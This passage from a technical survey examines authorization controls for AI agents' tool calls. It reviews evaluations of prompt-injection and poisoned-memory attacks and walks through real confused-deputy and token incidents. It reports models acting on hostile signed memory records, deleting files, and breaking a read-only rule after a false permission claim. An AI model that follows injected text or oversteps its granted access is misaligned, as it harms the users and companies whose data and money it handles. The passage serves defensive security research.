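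For a paper in June 2026, the developer of a control named ScopeGate audited specific versions of public code, such as LlamaIndex 0.14.23. Later releases may differ, and the audit didn't cover the internals of Stripe's remote server. The developer also used LangChain's default code to send an unauthorized payout to a simulated payment service. The payout went through, but ScopeGate denied the identical call.

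With these defaults, a false premise has no PDP to mislead, because the agent's call is itself the decision. ScopeGate adds a PDP and a PEP, and a call has to get through five stages:

1. **Scope:** the agent may use this tool.
2. **Authorization:** the argument values, such as the payee, are ones the policy permits.
3. **Money ceiling:** the amount is a real number within the limit.
4. **Idempotency:** the call carries a key that keeps the same payment from running twice.
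5. **Default deny:** anything that no rule has allowed stops here.

The list of permitted values has to come from outside the model's output. In one test, the policy listed a single verified merchant account, and hostile text led the model to request a payout to a different one. The authorization stage denied the call because the account wasn't on the list. If the model could also write the list, the same hostile text could lead it to add the attacker's account.

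ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. A language model then played the attacker for 40 rounds and produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate denied. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The developer also ran a sweep of 27 models to measure how often they attempted a forbidden action, regardless of whether a control would allow it. Cheaper models did so 60.3% of the time on average, and flagship models 18.9%.

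ScopeGate's main tests concern payments, where a list of approved payees works well because the money goes to the account the agent names. A list of approved case numbers would help only if it came from the case database.

### A valid signature on hostile text

The closest test of what a signature adds comes from Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The agent in these experiments manages files and can delete them. It also reads records from a long-term memory that an attacker can partly control. A program outside the model verifies a signature on each record and drops any record that fails. (The "signature" is an HMAC, so the verifier holds the same secret key as the signer. It can't prove anything to an outsider.)

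The attacker doesn't need the signing key if a legitimate program collects outside material for the agent's memory and signs each record it stores. That program also signs any text it stores that an attacker wrote. The check then correctly admits the record, because the signature shows only which program stored the text.

Leong measured what happened at several points after that, and the figures are easy to confuse.

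| Layer | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check on memory records | Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records that got through | 0 of 750 |
| Model | Trials in which the model tried to act on a validly signed hostile record | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1: 100%; GPT-5-nano: 62% |
| Gate before the tool, with no permission issued | Attempts that ran | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano: 0% |
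| No gate on the requested action | Trials in which the request reached the tool | GPT-4.1-mini: 38%; GPT-4.1-nano: 100% |
| Gate before the tool, with a valid permission for one folder | Trials in which the agent deleted something in that folder | 31 of 42 |

The 0 of 750 is a test of software. The program rejected those records before any model saw them, as its code required.

The attempt rates, from 100 trials per model, measure the models' behavior. The signature probably wasn't what persuaded them, because in a separate test GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call at least 99.4% of the time when shown a forged record.

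The gate is a second program between the model and the tool. It requires a token for the specific action, and the program that signs memory records normally can't issue one, so none of the attempts by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano ran. In the next row, the gate didn't cover the action those two models were asked to take, so the 38% and 100% aren't failures of the gate.

The last row comes from a later test on a real folder of files, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before the model ran, the surrounding software issued a token for one folder and hid the token from the model. The gate stopped all 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder. When the hostile record named a target inside the folder, GPT-5.1 and Gemini deleted something in all 14 of their trials and Claude in 3 of 14. Claude's figure rose to 8 of 14 when Leong raised a cap on reply length that had been cutting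 off its answers.

In those 31 trials, the token was genuine and the folder was correct. The gate had no rule about who wanted the deletion, and it didn't rely on anything in the hostile record. This is closer to the variant in which Alice really has an open case and the hostile email cites it correctly than to the one with the invented case number. It shows an agent misusing a valid permission rather than obtaining one through a false fact.

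Another of Leong's experiments comes closer to testing a false premise. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access, the user always asked for a deletion, and only the memory record varied. When the record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models called the delete tool in 53 of 150 trials. They never called it when the record gave an operational reason instead, when it forbade the deletion, or when there was no record. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 50 of the 53 calls and GPT-5.5 for none. So a single false claim about permission was enough to make GPT-4.1-mini break a written rule. But the experiment had no PDP or signed verdict, and the model interpreted the rule itself.

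These figures come from an October 2026 revision that withdrew several headline claims of the August version. Leong has not released the code or data, and nobody else has replicated the results.

### Where two running systems get their facts

The Open Agent Passport is closer to the worked example because it signs a record of each decision before the tool runs. Its rules compare the tool call's parameters with the passport, a signed document that lists the agent's permissions and limits. A registry issues the passport, so the agent can't raise its own limits, but the agent writes the parameters.

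The rules can't make external calls or use outside state, and Uchibeke's argument that the same inputs always produce the same decision depends on this restriction. The restriction also keeps decisions fast, but it means that a rule can't query a case database to check whether a case is open. Other software would have to look up the answer and add it to the request.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest, with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. In the easiest tier, where the policy allowed any recipient and high amounts, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. Of the 586 requests that reached the policy check, the system allowed 581. The other seven successes came before the system was fully connected. The system signs every decision, so it presumably signed most or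 all of those 581 approvals, which were correct under the policy even though people had tricked the model into requesting the transfers.

In the hardest tier, none of 879 attempts succeeded. What this result shows depends on the policy, which Uchibeke describes in two ways. One description gives the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so no transfer could have gone through. The other permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits, in which case the 879 failures would be evidence that participants couldn't get around the list. The denials fit the first description better, since 1,453 of the 2,419 across the whole contest were for a capability the agent didn't have, and 412 were for a forbidden recipient.

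The participants chose their own tiers and couldn't read the policy for the hardest one. Even if they had read it, a false premise would have helped them little, because misstating the recipient or the amount only changes the transfer. The system's refund policy, which takes a reason code from the agent, would have been a better test.

*aiAuthZ* puts the policy on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent can't read or rewrite the rules. It also uses the user's signed messages to establish who is asking. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the role of the user who signed it, even if other text claims to come from the owner. The agent still supplies the tool call's arguments.

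In *aiAuthZ*, the gateway's developer tested 15 models on eight scenarios based on real agent failures and counted an attempt if a model made the dangerous call in any of five runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest, refused three. The gateway stopped every attempt, but the test guaranteed that result because the caller was never an owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges this and concludes only that the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

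A test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, is more informative because it also measured the effect on ordinary tasks. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models would have completed an attack without the gateway, so the gateway prevented no successful attacks on these tasks.

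The most relevant result compares the full design with a reduced version that had rules about arguments but no verified user. The full design blocked all nine failure cases, and the reduced version blocked four. In the other five, someone pretended to be the owner and requested an action the owner was allowed to take. A rule based only on the action must allow it for both the owner and the impostor or for neither. This shows the value of getting one premise, the user's identity, from a source the agent can't influence. But the reduced version omitted the identity instead of accepting one supplied by the agent, so the two versions differed in policy as well as in the source of the identity.

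Verified identity wouldn't have stopped the attack with the invented case number, because Alice had asked her agent to draft replies and the call would have carried her authority. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that when hostile text takes effect under the active user's own authority, only that user's rules on arguments and rates constrain it.

A gateway also works only if the call passes through it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in file, web and command tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

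### How much a zero is worth

In each of these tests, the person who built the control also tested it. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but developers tend to test the attacks they designed for. Leong reports one bypass in 473 attack cases, when the software accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future. Only 33 of the cases exercised the checks. The other 440 never reached the gate and counted as "not bypassed" because no permission had been issued.

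Small samples limit what the other results can show. ScopeGate wrongly denied none of its 10 legitimate calls. If those calls were a random sample, the true rate of wrong denials could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For the 29 adaptive attacks, the corresponding limit on the success rate is about 10%. More trials would lower these limits, but repeating the same few prompts would not. One of Leong's experiments collected 41,455 responses from only 44 distinct prompts, so it measured how consistently the models respond more than how they handle new attacks.

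The definition of an attempt can affect the measured rate more than the sample size does. In 14,294 trials with varied hostile prompts, Leong found an average attempt rate of 1.2% when only deletions that named the protected folder counted. The rate rose to 12.9% when deletions of a parent folder also counted, which would normally remove the protected folder too, and to 20.2% when any deletion counted. Leong fixed the first definition in advance and chose the second after seeing the data, but the second seems closer to what a company would care about.

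A low attack success rate can also come from the test setup. With one arrangement of messages, Llama 3.3 70B made no deletions in 100 trials, even when the system had authorized them. In a repeat with one more user message telling it to proceed, the model made a deletion in all 50 trials. Someone who ran only the attacks might have concluded that the model was resisting them.

Finally, the attempt rates in these tests show how often a control would have to stop an attempt, not how often a breach would occur. Most of the tests used simulated payments, simulated deletions or a folder of test files. The harm in a real company would also depend on its other controls and on what its tools can reach.

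### Changing only the source of a fact

None of these studies changes only the source of a premise while keeping the policy and the signature the same. Several other projects from 2026 come close:

- *AGATE* (2026) includes a false approval. An agent is supposed to process two refunds only if the user has given standing permission, and a memory file controlled by the attacker claims that the user has. With no tools declared for the task, the system denies the refund. With a broad declaration, the refund tool is already eligible, and the system has to catch the problem through its rules on data. The comparison therefore changes the policy.
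- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a rule that accepts certain arguments only if the user supplied them or they appear in records the operator maintains. Here the source is part of the policy.
- *ToolFence* leaves the decision to a language model that sees source labels. Changing a label could also change how the model interprets everything else, so the decision rule doesn't stay fixed.
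- *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) binds a proof to a hash of the context. This would reveal a value that someone substituted later, but not one that was false from the start.
- *Conflux* (2026) limits an action to what everyone recorded as influencing it may do, but assumes that those records are accurate.

The customer-service example would make a direct test possible. The policy would be the full rule, written so that it reads plain fields:

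```
allow get_customer if
    the subject is on the list of support workers, and
    case_open is true, and
    case_customer equals the customer in the request, and
    case_worker equals the subject
```

The agent would state all three case facts in every call. In one arm of the experiment, the gateway would copy them into the request. In the other, it would discard them and fill the same fields from the case database. Both arms would use the same policy file, PDP, signing key and receipt format, so any difference in the decisions would come from the source of the facts.

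The tasks should include real, invented and closed cases, as well as cases that belong to another customer or a colleague. Half the tasks could include hostile text, to separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. Researchers would record each agent's calls and run the same calls through both arms. They would count how many records each arm released in violation of the company's rule and how many legitimate requests it denied.

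If the database is accurate and current, the arm that checks it can't release a record on a false case, so finding no such releases would only confirm that the software works. It isn't known how often agents state false case facts, which is how often the arm that relies on those statements would go wrong. It also isn't known how many errors the lookup itself would cause. A database that runs an hour behind would deny some requests about newly opened cases and allow some about cases that had just closed. Testing several delays would show how current the database has to be.

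Recorded calls can't show what an agent does after a denial, so the experiment also needs live runs. An agent that learns its case is closed might tell the user, or it might try other case numbers until one works. If the facts come from the database, guessing could succeed only if the agent found a case that met all the conditions. An agent that supplies the facts itself could just state that the case was open.

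Another comparison would keep the source of the facts the same but remove the signature, sending the verdict to the tool server over a secure connection instead. The number of wrongly released records shouldn't change. Researchers could also give auditors only the receipts from the arm that accepts the agent's facts and ask which calls relied on real cases. The two-worlds proof implies that the receipts won't help them tell. Researchers could then add the source of each fact to the receipts and repeat the test.

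Failures in earlier tests suggest some precautions. Researchers should first confirm that each agent completes authorized requests in the same setup. They should define a wrong release in advance, report technical errors separately from refusals, and let outside attackers read the policy. They should also use distinct tasks instead of repeating a few prompts. If 300 independent tasks produced no wrong releases, the rate of wrong releases on tasks of that kind would be below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

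## Incidents in deployed systems

Real systems have failed because they relied on facts that the requester controlled, although no experiment has yet isolated the source of a fact. None of the incidents below exactly matches the worked example, in which a PDP signs an "allow" because of a false fact in the caller's request, but several come close. The table lists the incidents roughly from most to least similar.

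| Case | False premise | Where it came from | What carried a signature | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows logins, 2014 | The user belongs to an administrators' group | The user | The ticket that repeated the claim | The login server rejects forged group lists |
| SSL.com certificates, 2024–25 | The applicant controls a web domain | SSL.com's reading of the applicant's email address | The certificate | SSL.com stopped using the faulty method |
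| nOAuth, disclosed 2023 | The user owns an email address | The settings of the attacker's own organisation | The login token containing the address | Microsoft leaves unverified addresses out of tokens for newer apps |
| Entra Actor tokens, 2025 | A Microsoft service is acting for this user | The requester | A token that didn't cover the user's name | Microsoft closed the route between organisations and restricted the tokens |
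| Instagram support, 2026 | An email address belongs to the account holder | The requester | Nothing reported | Meta disabled the tool until it can add the missing check |
| Next.js, 2025 | The site's own check has already run | The requester | Nothing | The server validates the claim or discards it |
| Amazon CloudTrail, 2020–21 | The service is acting for the storage owner | An assumption in the owner's policy | Nothing reported | The policy names the account the service must be acting for |
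| Copilot Studio, 2026 | None needed | Not applicable | Nothing reported | Microsoft closed one route for stealing data |

### False facts under valid signatures

The closest match is a flaw disclosed in 2014 in Windows login servers that use the Kerberos protocol. The login server gives each user a ticket containing a signed list of the user's groups, such as "Domain Admins". When the user requests access to a service, the server checks the signature on the list and copies the list into a new ticket for that service. Microsoft's *Additional information about CVE-2014-6324* (2014) explains that the check could accept a forged list, so any user could claim to be an administrator and receive a genuine ticket that repeated the claim. WithSecure's *Digging into MS14-068, Exploitation and Defence* traces the flaw to the server accepting some kinds of checksum that anyone can compute because they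 need no secret key. Attackers were already using the flaw in a limited number of targeted attacks when Microsoft released the fix.

Like the tool server in the worked example, the service that received the ticket verified a real signature from the right signer, but the contents were false because the signer had copied them from the requester. The main difference is that Windows already had an authoritative source for group membership and a check meant to stop users from changing it. Microsoft only had to repair that check, whereas the stateless PDP has no check on the case number. Another difference is that the login server signed a fact about the user and left the decision to the service, while a PDP signs the decision.

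Certificate authorities such as SSL.com sign their conclusion that the holder of a key controls a particular web domain, and browsers rely on the resulting certificates. One way applicants could show control was through an email exchange. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-43918* (2025), SSL.com could issue a certificate for the domain in the applicant's email address even if the applicant hadn't otherwise shown control of that domain, although many people have email addresses at domains whose websites they don't run.

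The applicant used a real email address, and SSL.com's software drew the wrong conclusion from it, much as the gateway in the `transfer_funds` example could label a payment abroad "domestic". After a researcher reported the problem, SSL.com disabled the method and searched every certificate it had issued that way. SecurityWeek reported that the search found ten more bad certificates, some dating back to June 2024. TrackSSL's *Could SSL.com's latest vulnerability lead to browser distrust* says that SSL.com described those ten as non-fraudulent. The company could run this search because it knew which validation method it had used for each certificate. An auditor with only the receipts from the worked example couldn't run a similar search.

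In the nOAuth flaw, a signed token contains an accurate copy of an unreliable fact. Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, gives outside applications tokens that can include the user's email address. To support guest users, Entra lets an organisation record any address for a user, even one at a domain the organisation doesn't own. Some applications used the address to decide whose account to open. An attacker with their own Entra organisation could therefore log in to those applications as any user whose email address they knew.

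Omer Cohen of the security company Descope disclosed the problem in June 2023. Eric Woodruff of Semperis, another security company, describes a later test of 104 applications that let new users sign themselves up. The researchers used only their own test accounts and got into the "victim" account in 9 of the applications, including a human resources system. Some vendors believed they had already fixed the problem, and some also held security certifications, which evidently hadn't caught it.

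In Lampson and colleagues' terms, Entra was quoting the organisation about the email address, and the vulnerable applications treated the quotation as Entra's own assertion. One of Microsoft's changes added an optional field, in effect a provenance label, that indicates whether the address is verified. By the time of the Semperis research, Woodruff wasn't sure that Microsoft still supported the field. Microsoft also began leaving unverified addresses out of tokens by default, but only for applications registered after June 2023. A more reliable fix is for the application to identify users by two other fields instead of the address. One names the issuing organisation, and the other is a permanent user identifier that nobody can edit.

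### A signature that covered too little

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any organisation's Entra account. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's own services used to contact one another on behalf of users. Entra signed the Actor token, and the calling service then placed it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user and the user's organisation.

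An older Microsoft interface for managing Entra accepted these tokens without checking that the organisation in the signed part matched the one in the unsigned part. Mollema could therefore use a genuine token from one test organisation to act as an administrator of another. The token's signature was valid but didn't cover the facts that determined whose data the interface returned. A receipt in Farley's format has a similar gap if it leaves out the optional hash of the arguments.

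Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after the report. In August it also blocked the method Mollema had used, in which an application got Actor tokens for this interface with credentials that a customer could add. Comparing the two organisations would stop an outsider, but it wouldn't establish that the service was acting for the user it named. Within a single organisation, a service with an Actor token could name any user for 24 hours. Mollema thought the design should never have existed.

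Better binding would therefore have prevented Mollema's attack on other organisations, but it would not have helped in the worked example, where the PDP's signature already covered the invented case number.

### Instagram's support assistant

The best-known recent case involves an AI system, but no signed authorization decision was reported. Instagram had an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. The system failed to check that address against the one on the account, so it sent reset links to whatever address the requester supplied.

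Attackers used this to take over accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and gives 17 April as the start of the breach, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which attackers breached 20,000.

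Meta and its critics disagree about the cause. In its letter, Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the AI tool worked as intended. Baran (2026), in *The Meta AI hack shows why agents shouldn't decide access*, sees two failures. The system accepted a code sent to the attacker's own address as proof of ownership, but the code showed only that the attacker could read their own mail. The AI agent also made the access decision. Baran, whose company, Cerbos, sells a policy engine, argues that a separate policy engine should have made that decision.

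Baran wrote two days before the date of Meta's letter and relied on press coverage. If the letter is accurate, the missing comparison was enough to cause the takeovers, regardless of how easy the assistant was to persuade. A policy engine would have helped only if it got the account's registered address from Meta's records. If the assistant had instead sent it a field such as `email_verified: true`, the engine would have allowed the reset and could have signed that decision. But Baran wants the engine to draw on existing systems when it decides, so the proposal would cover this case if a company followed it fully.

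The hackers who publicised the method admitted that it failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Those accounts were better protected because a login also required something the attacker couldn't supply by typing it into a chat. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users authenticate again. It promised to check addresses against existing account information before relaunching the tool. This check is the same fix as connecting the PDP to the case database.

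### "The check has already run"

Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, lets a site run code called middleware before it serves a page. Some sites use middleware to check whether a visitor has logged in. The framework used an internal header to mark requests that had already gone through the middleware, which prevented endless loops. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) acknowledges that an outside request could carry the same header. The server then skipped the middleware, along with any login check in it.

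No component signed anything in this incident, and the false premise was about the authorization process itself. It resembles the one in Sankar and colleagues' example, where hostile text includes a claim that a customer has already agreed. People easily trust a fact out of habit when the system's own software normally supplies it, and the engineers had no visible reason to ask who else could write it.

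The fix makes the server validate the header and remove it if validation fails. Sites hosted by Vercel, which maintains Next.js, were safe even before the fix because a separate system handled their routing. Vercel calls this protection incidental. Vercel advises against using middleware as a site's only protection. A site that checked permission again when it fetched the data would have lost less.

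### When the requester borrows a trusted service's access

Amazon's cloud has produced cases much closer to Hardy's compiler. CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's account, can write its logs to storage in a different account if the storage owner's policy gives CloudTrail access. In late 2020, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the default policy didn't limit whose logs CloudTrail could write there. An outsider could set up CloudTrail in their own account and send its logs to a stranger's storage. Wiz's *Black Hat 2021* (2021) describes similar flaws in two other Amazon services, one of which let outsiders read private files.

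The outsider in these cases named a real storage area and made no false claim about it. The storage policy identified the service correctly but didn't test on whose behalf the service was acting. Amazon's remedy supplies that fact. As AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains, an owner can add a condition such as this one to the policy:

```
allow CloudTrail to write if
    aws:SourceAccount equals 111122223333
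```

The Amazon service fills in the source account, so the person who configured the service can't choose its value. A related condition, `aws:SourceArn`, can limit access to one resource, such as a single log. For outside companies that manage many customers' accounts, AWS recommends an "external ID", which the company generates for each customer and includes in its requests. AWS insists that the company, not its customers, control this value, because an attacker who could choose their own external ID could supply the victim's.

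This kind of fix also depends on customers changing their policies. Amazon added conditions to its defaults and alerted customers, but when Wiz surveyed a sample of cloud environments five months later, over 90% of the storage areas used with one of the services, Serverless Repository, were still vulnerable. Wiz cautions that the sample may not represent Amazon's customers in general.

A service can also have the right rule and fail to apply it. AppSync, another Amazon service, is supposed to reject a request that names a role in somebody else's account. Datadog's *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) reports a way to bypass that check and use AppSync's access to reach other customers' data. Amazon fixed the flaw within five days and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

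MCP's documentation describes a possible confused-deputy attack but names no incident. An MCP proxy server connects many agents' client programs to an outside service, which uses one fixed identifier for the proxy. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may record this and skip the approval screen next time. An attacker who registers their own client with the proxy can then use that approval, which the user gave while using a different client, to get access as the user.

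Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a proxy to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and to check that record before contacting an outside service.

### Injected instructions without a false fact

Prompt injection can cause the same harm even when every fact is correct. In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale imagines a user who asks an agent to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggering a password reset. The result resembles the Instagram takeovers, but Instagram's system failed to check a claim about an address, while Kale's agent has valid credentials and permission to make the change. Looking up more facts about the account wouldn't reveal that nobody had asked for the change.

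Kale's real example is a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, to which Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-21520. The patch blocked one route for stealing data, but Kale argues that it did not fix the underlying problem. The two causes can also combine, as they did in the worked example.

### What incident reports leave out

These incidents don't show how often such failures happen. Meta's letter doesn't give the number of resets the support tool handled, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 20,225 people affected. The nOAuth test does give a rate, but it covered only applications that allowed self-sign-up, and it measured how many were vulnerable, not how many attackers had broken into. Researchers found most of the other flaws by looking for them, and they tend to look at large, widely used products.

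Failures that leave a normal-looking record are also less likely to be recognised as incidents. Neither issuing an Actor token nor reading data through the affected interface created a log. Changes were logged, but they would have looked like a real administrator's work to anyone who didn't know about a small mismatch in the names. Microsoft's internal data showed no abuse, which is reassuring only to the extent that the data would have revealed it. In Datadog's AppSync case, the logs would have shown what looked like normal AppSync activity. Woodruff rates nOAuth as difficult or impossible for a victim to detect, partly because the attacker never logs in through the victim's own organisation.

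The Instagram takeovers were unusually visible: strangers posted political messages from famous accounts, and instructions circulated on Telegram. Even so, Meta discovered the problem six weeks after the first recorded breach. It would probably be harder to notice an agent reading one customer's address based on an invented case number, because the receipt would be valid and there would be no public sign of the breach.

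The lack of an exact match among these cases is weak evidence that the pattern is rare. Probably few companies sign verdicts on agents' tool calls yet, because the standards and receipt formats are so new. Those that do would have to check past approvals against the authoritative source, such as the case database, to learn whether any had relied on a false fact.

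## Defences: checking the facts, or limiting what unchecked facts can do

Meta plans to repair Instagram's support tool by comparing the address a requester types with the one on the account. Comparing a claim with an authoritative record is the most direct defence, but a PDP can't always reach the record. When it can't, a company can have the source sign the fact, limit what an unchecked fact can do, check who influenced the call, or at least record which facts nobody checked.

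Three versions of the `get_customer` call show how these defences differ. In each one, Alice's agent requests the record of cust-12345. In the first, a hostile email supplies an invented case ID, case-99999. In the second, there is no attacker, and the agent copies the ID of a closed case, case-67890, from Alice's old notes. In the third, Alice has an open case for this customer, and a hostile email cites it correctly. The table shows what happens if the company adds each defence on its own to the setup in the worked example.

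| Defence | Invented case, from a hostile email | Closed case, from Alice's notes | Real open case, from a hostile email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PDP looks the case up | Denies | Denies | Allows |
| The case database signs the fact | Denies | Denies, once old statements expire | Allows |
| Unchecked facts may only narrow a permission | Number gains nothing | Number gains nothing | Number gains nothing |
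| Everyone who influenced the call needs permission | Denies | Allows | Denies |
| The number must come from an approved tool | Denies | Denies | Denies if the agent copied it from the email |
| The verdict covers one exact action | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The verdict labels each fact's source | Server can refuse | Server can refuse | Server can refuse |

Under the company's policy, "allow" is the right answer to the third call, even though the agent then sends the address to a stranger.

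### The PDP looks the fact up

A PDP connected to the case database can apply the full rule, which requires that Alice have an open case for this customer. It needs only the customer number from the agent. ScopeGate uses a simple version of the same defence, storing the authoritative list of approved payees beside the policy.

The lookup takes time. Gazitt notes that a busy login service may have only a few milliseconds for each request. A PDP can still answer in that time, because it can run inside the login service's process and the login service already has all the inputs. The login service also decides only once for a token that the client may use many times. A case lookup, however, has to query another system on every call. The delay hardly matters for a support agent, because a language model usually takes longer to write a tool call than a database takes to answer a simple query. It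 matters more for software that makes thousands of calls a minute.

The lookup also makes access depend on the case database. If the database goes down, a PDP that denies when in doubt will refuse every request, including those about genuine complaints. Keeping a copy of the open cases next to the PDP would remove both the delay and the dependence. But the copy would lag behind the original, and the PDP's operator, who may be an outside vendor, would have a list of customers who have complained.

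A lagging copy produces false denials, for example when a customer opened a case two minutes ago. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists a draft profile that could help by letting a PDP mark a denial as "requestable", so that the PEP can submit a request for access. After someone approves the request, the PDP can evaluate the call again, so it still makes the final decision.

Even a perfect lookup can be out of date by the time the tool runs:

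```
10:00:00.0    the PDP reads the database: case-67890 is open
10:00:00.2    a colleague closes the case
10:00:00.5    the tool server returns the record
```

Half a second is harmless here, but the tool server in the worked example accepts receipts for up to a minute, and a payment could depend on a balance that changes constantly. *Conflux*, a design by two researchers at Oxford, addresses the same problem for permissions. Its software must repeat the check just before the action runs, and must not run the action if the policy version changes after that second check. For the case number, the tool server could read the case and the customer record in a single database transaction, but only if both are in the same database. Otherwise a small gap remains.

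### The source signs the fact

If the PDP has no connection to the case database, the database can sign a statement that somebody else delivers. The agent itself can deliver it, because it can't change the statement or forge another:

```
issuer      case database
claim       case-67890 is open, for cust-12345, assigned to alice@example.com
request     hash of this get_customer call
audience    the company's PDP
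expires     one minute after issue
```

The database won't sign anything for case-99999. For the closed case, the agent could have only a statement signed before it closed, so the expiry time determines how long the agent can keep using the case after that. A capability issued by the case system would work similarly and would also grant the right to read the record.

If the statement is tied to one request, the database has to be available when the agent makes that request. Most of the delay of a lookup therefore remains, and the company avoids only the direct connection between the PDP and the database. A statement valid for an hour and for any request would need the database less often, but it could be wrong for up to an hour.

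The PDP also has to know whose signature counts for which fact. In Lampson and colleagues' terms, each source "controls" only certain statements.

| Fact | Who can vouch for it | What that source can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is the user | The login service, in an identity or access token | Whether she is working on this case |
| The agent is running approved software | The computer's hardware, by attestation | Whether the text the model wrote is true |
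| The case is open | The case database | Whether the person who opened it is the customer |
| Alice wants this lookup | Alice, on a screen the agent doesn't control | Whether the case is still open |

Attestation is a statement about which software a computer has loaded, signed with a key held in the computer's hardware. It would reveal that an attacker had replaced the agent's program. In the worked example, the agent runs the right program but has read a hostile email, so attestation would succeed even though the case number is false.

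Transaction tokens show how easily a signature can extend to facts the signer never checked. A request that enters a company's network often passes through several internal programs, and each needs to know who started it and what they asked for. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose that a central token service sign these details in a short-lived token, which every program passes on unchanged. The token in their example lasts six minutes. It describes a purchase of Microsoft shares:

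```
action           BUY        from the outside request
ticker           MSFT       from the outside request
quantity         100        from the outside request
customer_type    US, VIP    computed inside the network
```

The design protects all four values from a compromised program in the middle of the chain. But the signature covers them equally, and only comments in the draft's example show which ones came from outside. A real token wouldn't include those comments because its contents are in JSON, which doesn't allow them.

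Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the token service copy details from the requesting program, derive new values from them, or add its own. The requesting program may even use an unsigned object it wrote itself to state whom the transaction is for, although the token service must first authenticate the program and check that it may have the token. They call the service "authoritative" for the set of claims in the token, but this only means that it decides which claims to include, and those claims may still be false.

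Suppose the gateway passes an invented case number, case-99999, to the token service, which copies it into the token. Every program further down the chain then receives that number under a valid signature. If the token service instead queries the case database and adds the result to the token as a computed value, all of those programs can use the result of that one lookup.

The draft also says that not every program should be able to have every kind of fact put in a token, and it leaves those policies to each company. In its example, a gateway that handles a user's request is allowed to get a token containing a payment amount, but a program further down the chain is not. Under the draft, replacement tokens may not expand the permitted actions or change the user, but they may contain additional values. If a program further down the chain grants access because of one of those values, the permission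 still expands.

In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes using the existing actor and subject fields to carry information about agents in these tokens. This would help a policy distinguish an agent from the user it acts for, but it wouldn't make the agent's case number more reliable.

### Unchecked facts may narrow a permission but never widen it

A company that cannot check every fact can still write its policies so that nobody gains anything by lying about the unchecked ones. COAZ-MCP, the newer OpenID draft for MCP calls, includes a rule of this kind. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, summarises the rule as treating everything a client or server declares as untrusted, apart from the user's verified identity, and forbidding policies from granting privilege based on those untrusted declarations. Baran's company contributes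 to the working group. The OpenID Foundation still lists COAZ-MCP as a draft, so the rule may change.

The rule can be stated as an inequality. Let V be the verified facts, r the requested operation and its target, and s everything else the caller asserts. Write ∅ for asserting nothing, and let D be 1 for "allow" and 0 for "deny". A policy is narrow-only if:

```
D(V, r, s)  ≤  D(V, r, ∅)      for every V, r and s
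```

For the same verified facts and the same request, an assertion can turn "allow" into "deny" but never the reverse. The request r has to include the target, here a customer number, because without it there is nothing to evaluate. The number determines which record the tool returns, so it isn't a reason for granting access.

The policy in the worked example, which accepts any case number in the right format, breaks the rule: without a case number D is 0, and with case-99999 it is 1. This policy satisfies the rule:

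```
allow get_customer if
    the subject is on the list of support workers, and
    the database links the subject to an open case for this customer, and
    the caller has not reported that an outside email prompted the call
```

The last condition might catch an honest agent's mistake, but a manipulated agent would leave out the email report because including it can only reduce the agent's access.

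The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't protect against callers who omit facts. A policy that allows a call unless the caller reports a legal hold satisfies the inequality, yet an agent that doesn't mention the hold gets the record. The rule ensures that a caller never gains more by lying than by omitting a fact, so the company still has to make omission safe. In practice, the verified facts alone must justify every "allow".

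Policies commonly deny a request when a required field is missing. If the caller supplies that field, the narrow-only rule means that no value can turn the denial into an approval, so the policy can never allow anything. The designer can at least discover before the system goes live that the field needs a better source.

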